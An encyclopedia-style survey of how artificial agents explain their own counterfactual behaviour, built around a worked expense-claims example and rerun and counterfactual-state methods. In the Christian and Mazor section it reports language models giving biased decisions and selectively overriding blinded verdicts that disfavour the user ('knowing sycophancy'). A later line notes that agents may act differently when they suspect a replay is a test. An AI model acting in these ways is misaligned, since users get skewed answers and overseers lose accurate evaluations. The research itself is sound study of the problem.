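# Counterfactual self-explanation and introspection in artificial agents

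## What the questions are and what makes an answer true

Counterfactual self-explanation is an artificial agent's account of how it would act in situations it is not in, or of which situations would lead it to act in a given way. An artificial agent is any program that takes in a situation and picks an action, such as a warehouse robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that answers messages or operates software. The people who build and supervise such agents want these accounts for practical reasons. For example, before a delivery robot meets a child on a scooter, an engineer would like to know whether it would stop. Introspection is relevant because an agent's answer may or may not draw on something inside the agent that outsiders cannot see.

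Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 analysed sentences of the form "if A had been so, B would have been so" in terms of closest possible worlds. On this analysis, such a sentence is true if, among the worlds where A holds, B holds in all those most like the actual one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to automated decisions. They proposed telling a rejected loan applicant what would have had to differ for the application to succeed, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, presented algorithms with which a robot describes its own control rules and answers queries from human co-workers. They noted that co-workers who can read the control code may still learn little from it, particularly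 where statistical methods produced it.

### Two questions and a contrast

In a forward question, "What would you do if ...?", the questioner describes a situation and asks what the agent would do. In a reverse question, "When would you do ...?", the questioner names an action and asks which situations would produce it. "Why didn't you ...?" is a reverse question about one real occasion, where the questioner wants to know what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently.

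What makes an answer true is the agent's policy, the rule, written or learned, by which it picks an action in each situation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) has a household illustration: a robot vacuum's policy may include reversing at stairs and cleaning around heavy objects. Often nobody wrote the rule down. It sits in the numerical weights of a neural network, but it still turns situations into actions. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function π from the set of states to the set of actions. In that notation the true answers are:

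- To "What would you do if *s*?": the action π(*s*) or, for an agent that acts partly at random, the distribution π(· | *s*), which gives each action its probability in *s*.
- To "When would you do *a*?": the set of all situations *s* for which π(*s*) = *a*.
- To "Why didn't you do *a*?", asked about situation *s*: the member of that set nearest to *s*, or the members, if several are equally near.

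"Nearest" needs a measure of distance. The simplest is the Hamming distance, the number of facts on which two situations differ.

### The expense-claims agent

In an invented example that later sections also use, a company has an agent handle employees' expense claims. The agent receives three yes/no facts about each claim: whether it is over the spending limit, whether it has a receipt, and whether it has a note from a manager. It escalates the claim to a person in the finance department if there is no receipt, or if the claim is over the limit without a note. It approves all other claims. The three facts make eight possible situations, so the whole policy fits in a table.

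| Row | Over the limit | Receipt attached | Manager's note | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | escalate |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | escalate |
| 4 | yes | no | no | escalate |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | approve |
| 6 | no | yes | no | approve |
| 7 | no | no | yes | escalate |
| 8 | no | no | no | escalate |

Answering a forward question takes one row of the table, while the reverse question "When would you escalate?" takes five (rows 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8), though simplifying the table can give a shorter sentence that covers them all. An answer to the reverse question can be wrong because it leaves out cases the agent would escalate or includes cases it wouldn't. "When there is no receipt" is right about every row it covers but misses row 2. "When the claim is over the limit" misses rows 7 and 8 and also includes row 1, which the agent approves.

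Now suppose an employee submits a hotel bill over the limit, with a receipt but no note. This is row 2, and the agent escalates it. The employee asks, "Why didn't you approve it?" The agent approves rows 1, 5 and 6. Row 1 differs from the hotel bill only in having a note, row 6 only in the amount, and row 5 in both. Two equally small changes would each have led to approval, so this claim has no single nearest counterfactual. Such ties are common but not universal. A claim over the limit with a note but no receipt has a single nearest approval, which is the same claim with a receipt.

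Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, analyse a three-feature function of this logical form. They start from the point that corresponds to row 1, an approved claim, and find that two of the three possible single changes flip the decision. They argue that, on the Stalnaker–Lewis reading, the complete answer joins the two with an "or". For the hotel bill, the complete answer would be that the agent would have approved it had the amount been within the limit, or had there been a note. Giving a complete answer requires finding every nearest situation. With many features the list can grow exponentially, and it can even be infinite.

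In practice, a questioner may get only one of the alternatives. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) calls this non-uniqueness the Rashomon effect and notes that it is unclear which counterfactuals, or how many, a user should see. Wachter and colleagues thought that several varied counterfactuals were often more helpful than the single closest one, and that the choice should depend on factors such as which facts the person can change. That seems right for the hotel bill. The employee has already spent the money but can still ask a manager for a note, so the counterfactual about the note is more useful to them. An auditor who wants to know whether the spending limit has any effect needs the one about the amount.

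Each answer also depends on facts it doesn't mention. "A note would have got it approved" is true only if the receipt stays attached. Given the receipt and the note, the amount doesn't matter, since the agent approves both row 1 and row 5. Ignatiev and colleagues use this to define a more concise kind of explanation, which names the facts to change and the facts to hold fixed, and guarantees the new decision whatever the other facts are.

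A counterfactual of this kind describes only the agent. As Wachter and colleagues stress, it requires no knowledge of how facts in the world depend on one another. We can tell from the policy that a note would have changed the decision, but not whether any manager would have written one. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this definition, which comes from one-off classification, needs to be changed for agents that act in sequence. The expense agent makes one decision per claim, while a driving agent makes thousands, each in service of some goal or plan.

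### Agents that act at random

The table gives one action for each row, but many agents can act differently in the same situation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and usually draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, therefore represent a model as a distribution over outputs given an input. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely continuation, and at temperature 1 it draws from the unadjusted probabilities. Temperature therefore affects what form a true answer takes. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested predictions of a model's single answer at temperature 0 and, separately, of its spread of answers at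 temperature 1.

Questions should then be about the behaviour rate, the share of repeated runs on the same input in which the agent shows a given behaviour. Suppose a language model takes over the expense desk and escalates the hotel bill in 80 runs out of 100. The true answer to the forward question is "escalate, about four times in five". Answering only "escalate" gives the most likely action but omits that the claim goes through in the other fifth of runs.

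Any measured rate is an estimate, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a rate *p* over *n* independent runs. For the hotel bill, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 runs and about 13 with ten. This noise limits how well any prediction can score. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured, among other things, how often a model gives up a correct exam answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each exam subject. For every model and test, they estimated a ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given the noise in the measured rates. They dropped cases that were too noisy or too nearly constant to rank. Without a ceiling, a low score could mean either that the predictions are bad or that there was nothing measurable to predict.

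Randomness complicates the reverse question too. "When would you escalate?" now needs a threshold, such as "in which situations do you escalate more than half the time?", and a counterfactual is a change that moves the rate across that threshold. Comparing one run before an edit with one run after it is a poor test, because at a rate of 80 percent the two runs will disagree 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) even if the edit has no effect. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note generally that single runs of a language model are not definitive evidence about its explanations. Pres and colleagues describe a suitable check for stated probabilities, which compares the model's stated chance of answering a question correctly with its share of correct answers over repeated samples. They grade the match with a proper scoring rule, which on average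 gives the best score for stating the true rate.

### Where a correct answer can come from

Running the agent in a situation is the most direct way to learn what it would do there, and when that is easy, there is little reason to ask the agent. Blandfort and Pawar point out that it is not easy for long tasks with tools and several parties, which are hard to construct and to measure faithfully. For the reverse question, the number of situations is also an obstacle, since thirty yes/no facts combine into more than a billion situations.

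A self-prediction is an agent's statement of how it would behave on an input, made without first acting on it. Suppose the expense agent correctly predicts that it would escalate a claim without a receipt. We can't tell from the prediction's accuracy alone where it came from. The agent could have relied on general knowledge, since nearly every expenses desk insists on receipts, or on last month's log of decisions, if someone had put it in the prompt. The internal workings that lead the agent to escalate may also have shaped the prediction, in which case the agent had access to something about itself.

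The source of an answer matters most when an agent is unusual. If a fault in training had led this agent to approve small claims without receipts, general knowledge would still yield "escalate", and an auditor who relied on that answer would miss the problem. Some kinds of behaviour are much more specific to the individual model than others. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of reliably measurable variation in behaviour that was specific to the individual model. It was about 0.04 for which exam subjects a model finds hard and up to about 0.97 for whether agents keep to a policy while carrying out tasks. A good general theory of AI models could therefore predict the exam results well but could hardly predict the policy violations.

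Binder and colleagues use simple examples to show where a correct self-report can come from. A model that correctly states its own name and maker probably has this from its training data or its prompt. A model that correctly reports being bad at three-digit multiplication may have seen a lot of negative feedback on its attempts, in which case another model with the same feedback could reach the same conclusion. A report begins to suggest introspection only when no such record exists. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds a requirement called grounding. The report must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model trained to describe itself as a transformer (the standard design of language models) is accurate but does not meet this requirement.

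Privileged access is what would set the agent apart from its observers. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) frame the question as whether a model has a kind of access to itself that an external observer with the same behavioural data lacks. Researchers disagree about whether a correct self-prediction made with such access is enough to count as introspection.

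### Prediction, explanation and faithfulness

A self-explanation is the agent's own account of what caused its behaviour, however it arrived at that account. It can be false even when the accompanying prediction is true. For example, given a claim within the limit that has neither a receipt nor a manager's note, the agent correctly predicts "escalate" and adds "because there is no manager's note". The actual cause was the missing receipt, since the agent still escalates when there is a note but no receipt (row 7). A finance manager would probably have accepted the agent's explanation anyway, because missing notes do matter for other claims.

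That is the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people; faithfulness is how well it matches what actually drives the behaviour. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on keeping the two apart. They warned that a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend may mistake the attached explanation for the program's real reasoning. In their view, human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the expense agent, the table determines which facts matter. A language model has no such table, and researchers cannot directly observe its decision process, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests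 rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe language models' self-explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating explanations as either faithful or not, because any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere. They preferred to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. "I escalate when there is no receipt" is a complete account of the expense agent for claims within the limit, but for claims above the limit it leaves out the hotel bill.

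## Rerunning the agent to answer both questions

Rerunning an agent means putting it in a saved situation, or in one built for the purpose, and letting it decide again. To find out what the expense agent would do with a hotel bill over the limit, an engineer can submit one to a copy of the agent that can't make payments. To answer a reverse question, the engineer varies the situation and sees which variants produce the action. In both cases, much can go wrong in saving or building the situation.

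### Debrief, a pilot that replayed its own decisions

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) described Debrief, a program that answered questions about an artificial fighter pilot after a simulated mission. A user could pick a line from the mission summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask why.

The pilot ran on Soar, a problem-solving system that holds the current situation as a set of attributes with values and repeatedly selects the next step to take. Developers marked which steps were decisions worth explaining. Each time the pilot took one, Debrief stored the event and every attribute value that had changed since the last stored event, so that it could later rebuild the whole situation. It did not record the individual rules behind the decision. In a typical mission, the pilot fired more than 6,000 rules, but Debrief stored only several hundred events.

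To explain a decision, Debrief rebuilt the situation and reran the pilot's decision process on the copy, cut off from the flight simulator so that nothing in the simulated world changed. It first ran the unaltered situation to check that the pilot still made the same decision. This check could fail because the pilot sometimes changed the situation before Debrief had saved it. Debrief then removed attributes one at a time and reran the decision. If the decision changed, the attribute mattered. When an attribute was an object with its own properties, such as the enemy aircraft, Debrief tested those too. Explaining the weapons decision took seven simulations of altered situations, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find which of its properties did. Debrief also used the runs that ended differently to report what the pilot might have done instead, which in this case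 was to fly toward the aircraft to close the distance.

Soar's learning mechanism turned the result of each simulation into a new rule, called a chunk, that contained only the features the decision process had used. The chunk for the weapons decision required, among other things, that the aircraft was the primary threat, that the pilot knew it was hostile, and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Whenever a situation matched this chunk, Debrief could conclude without another simulation that the pilot would use its weapons. This kept the number of simulations low, since a variant that lacked only an irrelevant attribute still matched. It also let Debrief recognise a similar decision later in the mission. Johnson observed speedups within a single mission and left transfer between missions to future experiments.

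When the pilot acted because something was missing from the situation, the learning mechanism Debrief used could not always trace the decision back to that absence. Developers got around this by recording missing information as an explicit value, such as "unknown".

A more general weakness of changing one fact at a time is that it can miss facts that matter only in combination. Row 4 of the expense table is a claim over the limit with neither a receipt nor a note. Adding a receipt gives row 2, adding a note gives row 3, and lowering the amount gives row 8. The agent escalates all of them, so a tester who changes single facts would wrongly conclude that none of the three matters. To avoid escalation, the claim needs two changes, a receipt plus either a note or a smaller amount.

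US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief and found its explanations very helpful for judging whether the artificial pilot behaved properly. They often wanted to question the beliefs mentioned in an explanation too, so Johnson added a way to do that. Johnson reported no measure of how accurate the explanations were. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006), in *Explaining Agent Behavior*, later objected that Debrief was too tightly coupled to the agent and hindered the agent's performance. They used a separate program to generate explanations, which reconstructs the situation from logged behaviour and knowledge of the agent's design. This program can serve many kinds of agent, but they acknowledge that its access to the agent's internals is indirect. Its users could ask only about the moment shown on the screen.

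### From logged decisions to a sentence

Debrief explained one decision at a time. Hayes and Shah wanted a robot to describe its policy in general, so it had to summarize many situations in a sentence that a co-worker could follow.

In their system, a programmer marks which functions in the robot's control code are actions and which variables describe the situation. As the code runs, the system builds a model of the policy by logging each state and the action taken there. The programmer also supplies predicates, which are yes/no tests on a state, each with a sentence template. For the expense agent, one predicate would test for a receipt, with the phrases "there is a receipt" and "there is no receipt".

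The algorithm for "When do you ...?" then works as follows:

1. Collect the states in which the named action dominates, meaning that the agent takes it more often than any other.
2. Apply every predicate to each of these states, which turns each state into a row of yeses and noes.
3. Find the shortest logical expression that is true of these rows and false of the rest.
4. Put the matching phrases into the templates and join them with "and" and "or".

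For the third step, Hayes and Shah used the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard procedure for simplifying logic circuits. It merges two rows that differ in a single fact, drops that fact, and repeats until nothing more can merge. The expense agent escalates rows 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. Rows 7 and 8 differ only in the note, so they merge into "within the limit, no receipt". Rows 3 and 4 likewise merge into "over the limit, no receipt". These two results differ only in the limit, so they merge into "no receipt". Row 2 merges with row 4 into "over the limit, no note", and no further merges are possible.

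The method then picks the smallest set of merged terms that covers every row. Only "over the limit, no note" covers row 2, and only "no receipt" covers rows 3, 7 and 8, so the answer needs both. The agent's sentence would be "I escalate when there is no receipt, or when the claim is over the limit and there is no note." This covers the five rows and no others. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of predicates.

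To answer "What will you do when ...?", the system works in the other direction, from situations to actions. It translates the questioner's description into predicates, collects the logged states that fit it, groups them by action, and describes each group. Asked "What will you do when a claim is over the limit?", the system would find rows 1 to 4 and answer that the agent approves the claim if there is both a receipt and a note, and otherwise escalates it. The answer can name more than one action because this forward question covers a whole class of situations.

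To answer "Why didn't you ...?", the system starts from the state where the person expected the action and searches for nearby states where the agent does take it. It describes the starting state and the nearby states, then reports the difference. For the hotel bill, it would find the two nearest approvals, rows 1 and 6.

Hayes and Shah tried the algorithms in three domains: a delivery task on a grid, the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and a robot that inspects parts. The controllers included hand-written conditional logic, a learned table of action values, and a neural network. When the inspection robot failed to inspect a part, a co-worker could ask why and learn that the stock-feed signal was off. The co-worker could then trace the problem to the feed without reading any code.

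The accuracy of the answers depends on the predicates. Without a predicate for the manager's note, the system could not distinguish row 1, which the agent approves, from row 2, which it escalates, because both are claims over the limit with a receipt. If the system counted both as escalations, it would answer "when the claim is over the limit or there is no receipt", which wrongly includes row 1. If it left both out, it would answer "when there is no receipt", which omits row 2. Gaps in the log can cause the same errors, because the model leaves out any state the agent never met during logging.

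Some policies also have no short description, and then the system can only reply that there are too many contexts to describe. If an agent escalated whenever an odd number of facts were true, minimisation would not shorten its description, because no two of its rows would merge. With ten facts, the full answer would have 512 clauses.

### Calling a fresh copy with facts removed

A language model receives its situation as text, so anyone can change that situation by editing the prompt and sending it to a new copy that has not seen the original. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) uses this method to compare asking a model a counterfactual question with rerunning it on the edited prompt. The forward question was what the model would have decided about a person if it hadn't known the person's race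 or gender.

Christian and Mazor took 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a promotion, and wrote each one for every combination of two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. Another 65 redacted prompts left out race and gender. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, both well behind the leading models of late 2026. Christian and Mazor measured each response as the log-odds of "yes" against "no", and treated the response to the redacted prompt as the true answer to the counterfactual question. The table gives the average distance from that true answer under each instruction.

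| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full prompt, then a redacted version to judge alone | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 means that the odds of "yes" were off by a factor of almost four. Asking the counterfactual question directly gave the worst results for both models, partly because it made them much more likely to answer "yes". Placing a redacted version in the same conversation did not fix the problem either, since the model had still read the original. Some of the average differences between groups shrank under these instructions, so a model can treat groups more evenly on average while its individual answers move away from what it would have decided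 blind.

Christian and Mazor next gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy and returns the reply. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24 percent of the time. When told to estimate the decision they would have made without knowing the person's race and gender, Qwen used it 8 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 35 percent. The prompts they wrote for their copies were often faulty. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but gendered pronouns remained in 18 to 33 percent of its calls and in 65 to 78 percent of Qwen's. Some calls described the case but left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

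The researchers gave the models a properly redacted rerun to see how they would use it. Both models mostly adopted the copy's decision. Their answers came closer to the blinded ones than under any of the instructions, and no significant bias for or against a group remained. Much of this follows from the design, since a model that repeats its copy's answer will agree with its copy. The experiment provides little evidence about self-knowledge, but it does show that the rerun supplied information the models failed to produce by reflection. An auditor can also read the copy's prompt and check what it left out.

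A second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. It used 60 disputes, each with an account from both parties. Christian and Mazor varied which party was the user and whose account came first, which produced 240 prompts. The blinded copy saw the parties only under labels such as Person D and Person Q. When given the copy's verdict, GPT-4.1 accepted it 83 percent of the time if it favoured the user and 76 percent if it did not. For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 percent. Christian and Mazor call the selective overrides "knowing sycophancy". The gap shows that the user's identity affected whether the models accepted the verdict, but the acceptance rates can't establish whether the models registered this as bias.

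Real results also helped more than imagined ones in an experiment on how agents choose actions. Some language-model agents choose by first writing out what they expect each possible action to lead to. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) compared these imagined results with real ones over 1,590 decisions. Real observations raised the accuracy of three models' choices by 8.1 to 11.0 percentage points, whereas the models' own simulations changed it by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. The simulations mostly restated beliefs the models already had. The models were predicting their environment, not their own behaviour, but letting a model imagine a rerun instead of performing one carries a similar risk.

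### What-if queries to a simulator

Editing a prompt is enough when the agent makes one decision about one text. But a car's behaviour depends on other vehicles, which react to it, so a rerun has to include them. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that runs such simulations from outside the agent. A language model queries a driving simulator and writes an explanation from the results.

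Suppose a user asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. The language model receives a description of the scene and can use four commands. *Remove* reruns the scene without a given vehicle, *add* puts in a new one, *whatif* forces a vehicle to make a given manoeuvre at a given time, and *what* looks up what a vehicle was doing. After each command, the model receives the simulator's results as text and drafts an explanation. The models could take up to ten rounds but used about five on average. In the lane-change example, removing vehicle 1 left vehicle 0 in its original lane, which identified vehicle 1 as the cause. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 had attributed the same move to space that vehicle 1 had supposedly opened up.

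The evaluation covered ten traffic scenes and five language models. Another language model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations in place of human readers. It rated the AXIS explanations as more correct for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale, with standard errors of around 0.3 on each score. Given these explanations, it also predicted the vehicle's destination better for four of the models and equally well for the fifth. Its predictions of the vehicle's next action improved for two models and got worse for three.

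These gains probably overstate AXIS's advantage somewhat. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the round whose explanation scored best on preference and correctness combined, while explanations written without the simulator offered no such choice. The qualitative results are more informative. In the five scenes where everyone drove rationally, AXIS picked out the main causes. In scenes with an irrational driver, it mostly missed the irrational behaviour, because a what-if procedure can only find causes that a person or model thinks to test, and the language models never proposed a run in which a vehicle behaved irrationally. AXIS also struggled when a hidden vehicle was the cause.

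AXIS also relies on the simulator's model of how each vehicle makes decisions. If the simulated car changes lanes where the real one would have braked, the explanation will be accurate only for the simulation. Debrief did not have this problem because it ran the pilot's own decision process.

### How many runs are enough

For an agent that acts partly at random, a rerun has to estimate a behaviour rate, and a comparison needs two of them. If the behaviour occurs at rate *p*₁ in the original situation and *p*₂ in the edited one, and each version has *n* independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

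√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ).

The standard error is largest when both rates are one half, where it equals √(0.5/*n*), so with 30 runs per version it is at most about 0.13. A shift of 50 percentage points is almost four standard errors, which is clear evidence of an effect. A shift of 15 points is little more than one standard error, and if the edit did nothing and both rates were near one half, a gap at least that large would still appear in about a quarter of comparisons.

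Suppose the language model at the expense desk escalates the hotel bill in 24 of 30 runs. It escalates the bill in 9 of 30 runs when a manager's note is attached, and in 20 of 30 when the bill lists a different city. The engineer can conclude that the note matters. The drop from 24 to 20 could be chance, so the engineer can't tell from these runs whether the city matters.

Detecting a shift of size *d* takes about 4/*d*² runs per version, assuming rates near one half, an 80 percent chance of detection, and the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A shift of 50 points needs about 16 runs per version, one of 15 points about 175, and one of 5 points about 1,600. If an engineer tries 20 edits that have no effect, the chance that at least one appears significant is 64 percent, so any edit that stands out is worth testing with a second set of runs.

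The unedited situation needs new runs too, because comparing the edited reruns with the single original run can mislead, particularly if that run went wrong. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how much. They took 62 failed runs by agents doing simulated back-office work for an online shop. For each, they restored the exact state before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with a proposed correction, and let the same agent continue five times. From the success rate of these continuations, they subtracted the success rate of five others that kept the agent's original action.

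Agents rerun from a randomly chosen step, with nothing changed, still succeeded in 27.7 percent of continuations. Without the subtraction, a useless correction would have received credit for all of these recoveries. With it, the random-step baseline scored −0.6 points, and the best of 13 models at proposing corrections scored +51.3, with a 95 percent interval from +40 to +63. Averages over 62 failures are fairly stable, but five runs per version give little information about any single failure. In one case, the correction succeeded in none of its five runs and the original action succeeded in three, a split that uneven being one that chance produces about one time in six.

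*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise compares distributions of outcomes. It resamples one step of a run from the agent's own policy, continues from there many times, and measures how much the outcomes shift. So far the method has been validated only on synthetic cases where the true cause is known.

Another way to reduce noise is to reuse the random draws. A program can pick each piece of a model's output by adding random numbers to the model's scores and choosing the option with the highest total. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) saves those numbers and applies them again when the model reads an edited prompt, so any change in the output comes from the edit rather than from new random draws. This gives an answer about one particular run, which behaviour rates cannot. It requires control over how the model draws its output, which customers of a hosted model often lack.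 Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's probabilities varied substantially between identical calls even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so they averaged 50 calls.

### When a rerun gives the wrong answer

A rerun is informative only if it restores everything that affected the original decision, and the conversation log is often not enough to do that. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points to hidden state, irreversible operations and outside services that change over time, none of which can be rebuilt from text alone. If the expense agent looked up the spending limit in a database last March and the company has since raised the limit, rerunning the March claim today may give a different decision even without an edit.

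Even a careful copy of an environment can omit something that affects the rerun. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and continued with a fixed script in place of a language model, so that any difference had to come from the restoration. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 matched.

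Two common checks would have missed the fault. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in every state because they shared the same error. The final grades also matched in every state, although the steps leading to them differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing an unedited rerun with the original run and publishing the rate of agreement. Where exact replay is impossible, as it may be with hosted models, they ask for evidence that restored and original runs have the same distribution of results.

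For agents with a long history, the questioner also has to decide what to edit. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish four kinds of edit: repairing an earlier error, attributing the same text to a different source, substituting neutral text of the same length, and inserting an error that never occurred. Each changes the agent's record of the world but leaves the world as it was, which can create situations that could never arise. Suppose the expense agent wrongly approved a claim last week and the claim has been paid. If an engineer deletes the approval from the agent's history but leaves the payment in the accounts, the agent faces a contradiction, and its reaction is weak evidence of what it would have done without the mistake. To learn that, the engineer has to restart the agent from before the approval or change the history and the accounts together.

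In long interactions, the edited run also diverges from the original. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web-browsing agent had chosen at its first step and let the agent continue. One step later, the original and the rerun chose the same action in only 28 percent of pairs, and they were often on quite different pages. An investigator can still compare how the two runs end, but a step-by-step comparison no longer makes sense because the agent faces different situations in each. To study one decision, it is better to restore the state just before it and make the edit there.

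Many other reruns are too slow, expensive or dangerous. Engineers will rarely repeat a day-long run 30 times, let alone 175, and they can't refund a real customer 60 times to estimate a rate. They turn instead to simulated shops and roads, which raise the same doubts about fidelity as AXIS, and an agent may behave differently if it suspects that a replay is a test. Reverse questions are harder still, because reruns can establish whether a particular edit changes the action, but someone must first propose the edit. With three facts on an expense claim, there are only seven alternatives to try, but an agent that plays a video game from raw images offers no list of facts, so researchers have to generate the altered states.

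## Searching for a situation that changes a learned policy's action

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The policy is usually a neural network, and its input is often an image or a long list of numbers. For example, one agent discussed below plays the Atari game Space Invaders from four consecutive frames of 80 by 80 pixels, or 25,600 numbers. Nobody can list every screen on which this agent would fire. Hayes and Shah's method, which logs the states an agent has met and simplifies them, would require predicates that raw pixels don't supply.

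Researchers have therefore mostly asked the narrower question about a single moment: why didn't the agent, in state *s*, pick *a′* instead of *a*? The nearest state in which it would, *s′*, is called a counterfactual state, and finding it is an optimisation problem:

minimise *d*(*s*, *s′*) subject to π(*s′*) = *a′*

Here *d* is the distance between states. In the methods below, a separate program searches for *s′* and presents it to a person. The agent supplies only its actions and, for some methods, the numbers inside its network, so a good explanation of this kind is not evidence that the agent knows anything about itself.

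### Exact search in small worlds

When the state is a short list of discrete facts, a program can solve the problem exactly. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from *s* and tests every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. A step changes a number by one or replaces one category with another. The search continues only through states where the action stays the same. Because it moves outward in order of distance, the first states it finds with a different action are the nearest. The program returns these states and the connected region around *s* where the action doesn't change.

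Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a simple taxi game in which each state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. When the taxi is at the passenger's location, the trained policy picks the passenger up. Changing the destination did not change this action, but moving the taxi by one cell or putting the passenger elsewhere did, as it should. In another state, the fully trained policy kept driving south throughout a region of 125 states. A half-trained policy drove the wrong way from the same state, and every single-step edit changed its action, which suggests that it had not learned a stable rule there.

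The search takes longer as the region grows, so for large state spaces Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops at the nearest counterfactuals. A more basic problem with images is that the exact answer may be useless. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues point out that an agent can give *a′* a high probability on images that people immediately recognise as fake, and on images with changes too small to see. An invisible change may well be the smallest one that works, but a person learns nothing from it. When they tried an existing method that edits pixels directly, it returned either the original screen or one covered in "snow", so the search needs to stay among images that look like the game.

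### Moving through a compressed representation

Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, introduced a generator that does this, and the 2021 paper developed it further. Building it takes three steps:

1. Split the agent's network in two. The first part turns the screen into 256 numbers, and the second turns those numbers into a probability for each action.
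2. Train another network to compress the 256 numbers to 128 and restore them. The aim is a space without "holes", where nearby points stand for similar internal states of the agent and few points decode to nonsense.
3. Train an encoder that reduces the screen to 16 numbers and a generator that redraws the screen from those 16 numbers plus the action probabilities. At the same time, train a third network to guess the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and train the encoder to make those guesses fail.

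The guessing network in step 3 makes the encoder leave out information about the action, so the generator has to get that information from the action probabilities. Without this network, the generator ignored the probabilities, because the encoder's numbers were enough to redraw the screen.

To explain a decision, the program finds the point *z*₀ that represents the agent's current internal state in the 128-number space. It then moves to a new point *z* by gradually reducing

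‖*z* − *z*₀‖² + log(1 − *p*(*a′* | *z*))

where *p*(*a′* | *z*) is the probability the agent's network gives to *a′* at that point. The first term keeps *z* close to where it started, and the second falls as *a′* becomes more likely. The program reads off the action probabilities at the final point and passes them to the generator with the original 16 numbers. The generator then draws the counterfactual state. In one Space Invaders example, the agent was moving left and shooting. The counterfactual state had one enemy fewer, and the agent's action there was to move right.

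Some of the pictures were clearly wrong. In the game Seaquest, where the player controls a single submarine, the generator drew two, although no screen in its training data had two. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared, so a viewer couldn't tell whether a shot was missing because it affected the agent's action or because the generator had failed to draw it.

### Whether people could spot a flawed agent

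In the 2019 paper, 30 people who were not experts in machine learning rated the realism of Space Invaders images from 1 to 6. Generated states averaged 4.0 and real frames averaged 5.0. The participants also rated their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing ten counterfactual states. Their ratings rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7. This result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.098), and self-ratings are weak evidence of understanding.

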